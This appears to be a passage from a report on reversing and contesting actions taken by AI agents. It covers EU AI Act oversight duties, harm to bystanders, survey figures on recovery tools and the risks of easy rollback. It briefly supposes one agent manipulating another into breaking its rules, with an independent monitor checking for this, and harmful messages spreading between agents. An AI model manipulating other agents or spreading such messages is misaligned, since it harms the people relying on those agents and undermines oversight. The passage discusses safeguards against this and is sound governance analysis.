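Chan and colleagues also suggest agreeing on reversal in advance. Two users could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its rules. Unlike Quoine's customers, both sides would know this before relying on the deal. Reversal could also help contain harmful messages that spread from agent to agent, if whoever runs the communication channel can withdraw them.

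*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to let the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output" and halt the system safely.

This duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

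Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the overseer power over the system, but not over other people who have relied on it. An employer could reverse a system's rejection of a job applicant, but not if that meant dismissing the person hired since. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, which probably excludes a stock-keeping agent in a small shop.

### People outside the transaction

An agent's action can harm someone who neither runs the agent nor deals with it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The operator may have a complete record, while the passenger has no notice of the cancellation, no reference number and nowhere to ask for a correction.

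Shi and DiFranzo treat *contestation*, the ability to challenge an action and have it reviewed, as separate from recovery. An operator can have excellent tools for reversing bookings and still never learn that a passenger wants one reversed. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected people may need to see only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to seek correction, not the agent's full log, which may contain other people's private information.

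Few published designs describe how to recover from agents' actions or contest them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Tools were clearly visible in 40 and monitoring records in 37, but recovery in only 2 and a way to contest actions in 1. Companies may have unpublished processes, and the sample favoured technically detailed documents, so these figures don't measure how many working systems offer a remedy.

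It is also difficult to bring a challenge if nobody can tell whose agent acted. Chan and colleagues expect that people may prefer to deal with agents that carry an identifier or are linked to a known person or company. Knowing who ran an agent does not settle who should pay.

Reversing an action can also harm outsiders. If the supplier reinstated the shop's 500 units by taking them back from another buyer, that buyer would have as good a reason to object as the passenger whose trip disappeared. A right to contest an agent's action should therefore also cover its reversal.

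### The cost of easy reversal

Neither side can safely rely on a deal that the other can easily undo. Chan and colleagues point out that online merchants would struggle to predict demand if customers' agents reversed orders at widely varying rates. A merchant might respond by delaying all shipments, including those for honest orders. Businesses may therefore resist rollback even where it would do more good than harm overall. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage rollback in such cases, as US law does by allowing customers to dispute card charges.

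Easy reversal can also make people careless. If someone else will pay to clean up, developers have less reason to build good safeguards and users have less reason to watch their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which users would pay a premium or part of each loss. They also ask whether access to rollback should depend on how reliable the agent is. A shop whose agents often entered wrong quantities might then pay more for each reversal or lose the right to request one.

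They leave open how people might abuse rollback. Suppose, for example, that a trader's agent buys a share for €100, and the trader can cancel any purchase within a day by calling it an agent's error. The trader can keep the share if the price rises to €110, or cancel if it falls to €90 and leave the seller with the €10 loss. A short deadline and a demand for evidence would make this harder, as would requiring whoever asks for the reversal to cover what the other side has lost by relying on the deal. An honest shop could still reverse its supplier order on those terms, but it would have to pay whatever the supplier had spent in the meantime.
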